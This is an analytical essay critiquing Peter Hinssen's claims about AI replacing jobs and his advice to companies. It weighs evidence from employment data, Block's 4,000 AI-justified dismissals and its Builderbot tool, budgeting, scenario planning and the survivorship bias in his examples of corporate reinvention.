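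The report's best example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, which reportedly replaced a team of 50 people who wrote clinical reports with three experts assisted by AI. That fits badly with the report's slogan that AI won't replace humans, only humans who don't use AI. The three who remained may well be better at using AI than the others were, but most of the posts disappeared because the work needed far fewer people. One team is also weak evidence about a whole economy, and the report does not mention whether the other 47 lost their jobs or moved elsewhere in the company.

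American employment figures are compatible with Hinssen's 10%. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. If AI is responsible, new graduates notice the loss of jobs far more than people already in work, who hardly notice it.

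AI is only a possible cause, though. The decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, in a year when only 21% of American workers used AI even occasionally, so something else probably started it. Companies had hired heavily after the pandemic, and higher interest rates gave them a reason to stop. AI could still explain part of the later shortfall. Even if AI explained the whole shortfall, 1.5 million jobs would be roughly 1% of American employment, far below 10%.

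Call centres are a closer test, because answering routine questions is among the things chatbots do best. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This is good evidence that an occupation exposed to AI can shrink, though the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. The fall is also smaller than one might expect after almost three years, and it has not happened everywhere. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business process firms in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

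AI may improve rapidly at tasks without replacing jobs at the same speed. A METR author points out that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double automation, because more capable AI tends to fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

The claim that all jobs will change is safer but less informative, because almost every job changes over a decade, with or without AI. It is informative only if it means that AI will change how people in every occupation spend their time, and by late 2026 this was true of only some occupations. Among employees whose organisations had brought in AI, 65% told Gallup in May 2026 that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but even among them, most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026,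 *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

AI can also change the jobs of people who never use it. Surveys of users miss this effect, which supports Hinssen's case. A call centre worker may get only the difficult calls once a chatbot handles the easy ones, and a lecturer who has never opened ChatGPT still has to decide how to mark essays when 94% of undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work.

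## His advice to companies and leaders

Hinssen bases his advice on two costs. He told Capgemini in April 2026 that "the cost of doing goes to zero" because IT projects that used to take years can now take weeks or days, for a fraction of the money. He also said that things change so fast that "the cost of waiting becomes catastrophic". Shortly afterwards he said more mildly that the first cost is going down and the second is going up, which is much easier to defend.

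### Block and its 4,000 dismissals

His main example is Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would dismiss more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees because AI tools let a much smaller team do more. Block's shares rose more than 20% before trading opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026). Hinssen says that executives have wanted to talk to him about nothing else since, and that they all want to be faster, smaller and "intelligence native". He understands the first two goals but admits that he is not sure what the third means.

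According to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its May letter to shareholders, every employee was using AI tools by early April. A system called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes to Block's live software, with people stepping in only to approve the release. By mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes as in January, and failures after a change had fallen by over 70% in a year.

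Block reported these numbers itself, and a count of code changes does not measure their value. The average per engineer would also rise if Block had mostly dismissed engineers who made few changes. The fall in failures is more impressive, but nearly two thirds of the period it covers, the first quarter, came before the dismissals. It may show that the tools work well, but it does not show that Block had to cut its staff by 4,000 to benefit from them.

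The business has kept growing. Gross profit rose 24% in the last quarter before the announcement, according to Estrada (2026), then 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third. So Block could do without those employees, at least for eight months, though it did not grow noticeably faster. Adjusted operating income rose 92% in the third quarter, to $923 million, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost entirely to Cash App's lending. The dismissals probably contributed more than that suggests, since Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which is about half of the increase.

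It is less clear that AI was the reason. In late 2023, when Block had around 13,000 employees, Dorsey told staff that "the growth of our company has far outpaced the growth of our business", as Fortune (2024) reported. Three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk in an efficiency drive. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that companies use AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look better. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada that new tools had convinced the leadership that small teams could handle much larger pieces of work. Both explanations could be true. If so, Block is a poor model for a company that never overhired.

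Dorsey had argued for one large cut because "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale". But on 4 November Block told more employees that they were losing their jobs, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which cites Business Insider. Block has not disclosed how many. It also rehired about four people in March, including one it had dismissed through a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), but four out of 4,000 is too few to suggest that Block regretted the cuts.

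Adams reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026) that Dorsey said in August other companies could copy Block's approach. Block has since begun selling its internal AI tools to other businesses on its Builderlab platform, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). This gives Dorsey a commercial reason to want other companies to copy Block.

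### When waiting is expensive

Falling costs alone are a reason to wait. Anyone who expects a computer to cost half as much in six months will hesitate to buy it today. Hinssen therefore needs to show that a company loses more by waiting than it saves.

To use invented numbers, suppose a project costs 100 now and its cost halves every six months. In a year it will cost 25, so waiting saves 75. Ignoring discounting, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the company gives up less than 75 in benefits, or 6.25 a month. A project that would bring in 5 a month should wait, while one that would bring in 15 a month should start now.

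The saving from waiting shrinks as the project gets cheaper. Once the project costs only 10, waiting another year saves 7.5, so a benefit of less than one a month is enough to justify starting. Hinssen's two claims are therefore more compatible than they first seem, because a company gains almost nothing by putting off a project that costs almost nothing. But waiting is then pointless rather than catastrophic, since a company that goes without a benefit of 5 a month for a year loses 60 and can still start afterwards.

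The company suffers a catastrophe only if it loses something it can't get back, such as customers who switch to rivals and never return. Hinssen's story of the engineer who built six months of planned software in two days makes this plausible for software companies, since a competitor could presumably copy their products just as fast. But if six months of features can be built in two days, a company that is six months behind can also catch up quickly, unless its customers have already left.

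Learning may be harder to catch up on. Hinssen told the UNLEASH conference in 2024 that companies would not get the benefits of AI "just out of the box" and would first have to structure their data properly. That work takes time, and next year's model won't eliminate all of it, so there is good reason to start preparing now, even if the company buys the expensive system later.

Mieke De Ketelaere, who led the Ghent masterclass with him, gave advice there that fits this well. She warned against buying AI that nobody in the company understands, because the company then depends on the seller, and against building everything in-house, which is slow and needs scarce experts. She recommended a small internal team that tests outside products and builds some of its own, because you have to "build enough to know what you're buying". In its report of the same day, however, nexxworks tells companies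 still "experimenting" with AI that they are already behind. De Ketelaere's advice seems better, since a small team can learn a lot before the company commits much money.

As far as anyone can tell, most companies have not yet lost much profit by waiting. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown since the previous survey. For many of the others, the monthly benefit in the illustration may so far be close to zero. Some of them may have already booked the spending but not yet seen the benefits, and a company whose main rival already profits from AI has more reason to hurry. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with a general warning of catastrophe.

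### What to stop doing

Hinssen wants companies to look for yesterwork before they look for new projects. At UNLEASH he told human resources leaders to think about the old things they shouldn't be doing as well as the new things AI makes possible. He thinks such work survives because starting a project is more fun than removing one. AI makes the advice more useful, because automation can hide waste. Somebody may eventually object if a department spends three days a month on a report that nobody reads, but probably nobody will if an AI agent writes it in a minute, and employees will go on filing it and answering questions about it.

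Yesterwork is hard to recognise. Hinssen sat on the board of a bank for four years and accepts that regulation makes some of a bank's governance necessary. Other controls look useless until they catch a problem. Block's November cuts included jobs in risk operations. The day before, the company had reported that losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables were up 65.6% year on year, to $601.7 million, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). The jobs may well have been yesterwork, but it will take time to find out.

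Hinssen attacks the annual budget more than any other old habit. He calls it a ritual in which people put "fake news in Excel", and says companies build one every November and can flush it down the toilet by March. In Lyreco's 2025 podcast *Peter Hinssen and The Phoenix Way*, he gave the budget only until mid-February. He was already arguing against annual budgets in a 2017 interview, five years before ChatGPT came out. AI strengthens his case, because a system that is too expensive or unreliable in November may be worth buying by spring.

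He told Lyreco that he wants to end the "fetishism of the annual budget", not budgeting and planning themselves. He advises companies to keep a long-term direction, which he calls a North Star, and be flexible about how they follow it. He doesn't specify what should go between the two, but a company could, for example, set a yearly limit on total spending and let managers move money within it every quarter.

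Forecasts from Block, the company his audiences most want to imitate, suggest that Hinssen exaggerates how quickly annual figures go out of date. In May, Block expected a gross profit of $12.33 billion for 2026, and by November it had raised this by only 2.4%, to $12.63 billion. But a company-wide total is easier to predict than each department's needs, so he may still be right about the spreadsheets.

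Hinssen's Unilever example confuses the annual report, quarterly reporting and the annual budget. In the Capgemini interview he says that the company abandoned the annual report, that its chief executive was tired of performing for analysts every quarter, and that the company went back to the annual budget after he left. The chief executive was most likely Paul Polman, who stopped full quarterly profit reports soon after taking over in 2009. Unilever went on publishing annual reports, as listed companies must. Reporting to investors less often may well have freed managers to think further ahead, but it has little to do with how a company divides up its money. Hinssen adds that the share price "went through the roof", but Polman took over near the bottom of the financial crisis, when most shares had a lot of room to rise.

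### Several futures instead of one plan

Hinssen recommends scenario planning instead of a fixed plan, and his model is the oil company Shell. He says Shell suffered less than its competitors in the oil crisis of the 1970s because a team had already written down what might happen, so the company "knew exactly what to do". He names Peter Schwartz as the famous planner there "in those days", but Schwartz joined Shell only in 1982. Pierre Wack led the work before the 1973 crisis. Hinssen also says the team mapped out everything that could happen, which is impossible. Scenario planners usually choose a few futures that differ in ways that matter to the company.

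Hinssen's latest book asks leaders to anticipate, adapt and be resilient. To illustrate these rather general terms, suppose a company runs a call centre. It could work out the staffing it would need if, in two years, chatbots handled a fifth, half or nearly all of its calls. It anticipates by tracking how many calls the chatbot settles without help. It adapts more easily if it has trained its staff for other work and signed short contracts with suppliers. It is resilient if people can take over on the day the chatbot starts giving customers wrong answers.

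This is probably his best advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his slogan that "the cost of waiting becomes catastrophic", which is a single forecast. A scenario planner would also consider a future in which AI tools become cheap, standard products that a latecomer can buy in an afternoon, and would look for steps a company could take now that make sense in both futures. De Ketelaere's small internal team would be a good choice, while dismissing 40% of the staff would be much harder to undo.

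Hinssen thinks leaders spend far too little time looking ahead. The Capgemini host put the split at 93% for the present and 7% for the Day After Tomorrow, but a limited search of Hinssen's own writing did not find those figures. In *Why organizations have to think about the day after tomorrow* (2016), he says everyone has a "Day After Tomorrow Deficit". The percentages are best treated as a rule of thumb, because nobody seems to have measured them. It is also not obvious that 7% is too little, since in a company of 1,000 people it would be equivalent to 70 working full-time on the distant future.

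### People, agents and urgency

Hinssen's idea of organising companies as networks also predates ChatGPT. In these networks, people join a group because they can contribute to a task or learn from it, and the group dissolves when the task is done. His example is GOJO Industries, the maker of Purell hand gel, where he says the only official title is chief executive, which exists only for legal reasons. He found meetings there strange because he could not tell who was in charge.

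Hinssen thinks the early experiments lacked the technology. Block shows how a network that includes AI agents might work. It tells shareholders that because its staff work remotely, it already records decisions, designs and progress in machine-readable form, so an agent can find out what a team is doing without anyone explaining it. That removes one practical problem of a loose network, which is that people spend a lot of time telling each other what is going on.

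It does not settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. At Block, a person still decides whether Builderbot's changes go live. The rule is sensible, but somebody who approves hundreds of changes a week may stop reading them carefully. A company that wants to do without managers will still need to name the person who is responsible for each agent.

Hinssen's last piece of advice is that leaders should tell a story that creates urgency without frightening people, because frightened employees resist change. He said much the same to Lyreco a year earlier, before Block's example made the advice harder to follow. If a manager presents Block as the model, employees are unlikely to hear "faster" and "intelligence native" and miss the 4,000 dismissals. Hinssen also believes that companies almost never reinvent themselves until they have had a "near-death experience", so he is asking leaders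 to achieve through calm storytelling what he thinks usually takes a fright. A manager would do better to tell people early which tasks will go and what will happen to those who do them.

### What the cases can show

The Ghent masterclass gave several examples of companies that had acted. The Belgian bank Belfius worked with the health insurer Alan to offer employees of its corporate clients online consultations, personal prevention plans and faster reimbursements processed by AI. nexxworks introduces the example by citing a 43% rise in burnout in Belgium between 2017 and 2022, but does not report any effect of the service on burnout. Online consultations with a psychologist are also useful without AI.

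Harvey, an AI assistant for lawyers, scans contracts in seconds, flags risky clauses and suggests precedents, so that junior lawyers can spend more time on strategy. nexxworks does not say how often Harvey is wrong or how long lawyers need to check its work. The most striking case, Novo Nordisk's reduction of 50 report writers to three, remains unconfirmed. nexxworks cites no source for it and gives no figures for the quality of the reports or the time they take. All three cases help readers imagine what AI could do in a company, but none includes enough information to work out whether the AI was worth its cost.

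Hinssen's larger cases are companies that recovered. Microsoft, in his telling, had become a bureaucracy that made mediocre products until Satya Nadella took over, moved the business to the cloud and taught its people a "growth mindset". Walmart changed course when it realised that Amazon was reaching more American households every week. It first tried to catch up by buying the online retailer Jet.com, on which Hinssen says it spent three and a half billion dollars and three years. Then it rebuilt its own shops and app around online orders, and became the second-largest online retailer in the United States. Walmart was in a hurry when it bought Jet.com, so the purchase is a useful warning to anyone worried about waiting too long that rushing can also waste money and time.

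Hinssen chose these companies because they succeeded, so their success doesn't show that a growth mindset helps. If 100 struggling companies adopt a growth mindset, 100 others do not, and ten in each group recover, the mindset made no difference. But an author who visits only the recovered companies that adopted it will find ten inspiring stories. To find out whether the mindset helps, he would also have to visit the 90 companies that adopted it and failed.

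One of Hinssen's own examples, Intel, illustrates the problem. He told Lyreco how much he used to admire the company, whose chief executive Andy Grove wrote *Only the Paranoid Survive* and insisted on watching for change. In the previous five years Intel had lost almost half its market value, while Nvidia was "running circles around them". A book about reinvention written in the 1990s would probably have presented Intel as evidence that Grove's approach works.

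Hinssen told Capgemini that Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, had stepped down a couple of weeks earlier, saying that he had "done digital" but could not do AI. McMillon in fact left at the end of January 2026, after twelve years in the job, and Walmart had announced his departure the previous November. The quote is Hinssen's retelling, and McMillon may have had other reasons to retire. But if he did feel that way, it weakens the case for learning from Walmart, because the person who led its digital recovery did not think the experience had prepared him for AI.

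Hinssen could reply that he never offered a formula. He told Lyreco that there is no "cookie cutter approach", and he wrote in his 2016 post that there is "no silver bullet". According to a chapter title in the Dutch edition of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2017), there are ingredients but no ready-made recipe. He is not entirely consistent about this, since the same book ends with nine rules for success, and in the post he says he has watched hundreds of companies and found approaches "that work".

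Still, the cases can be useful without proving a formula. Many managers believe that a large old company cannot change, and Microsoft's example is enough to show that one can. The examples also help managers picture the change, which a table of statistics would not do. But a board deciding whether to act this year also needs to know how many companies tried the same thing and failed, and Hinssen doesn't tell them.
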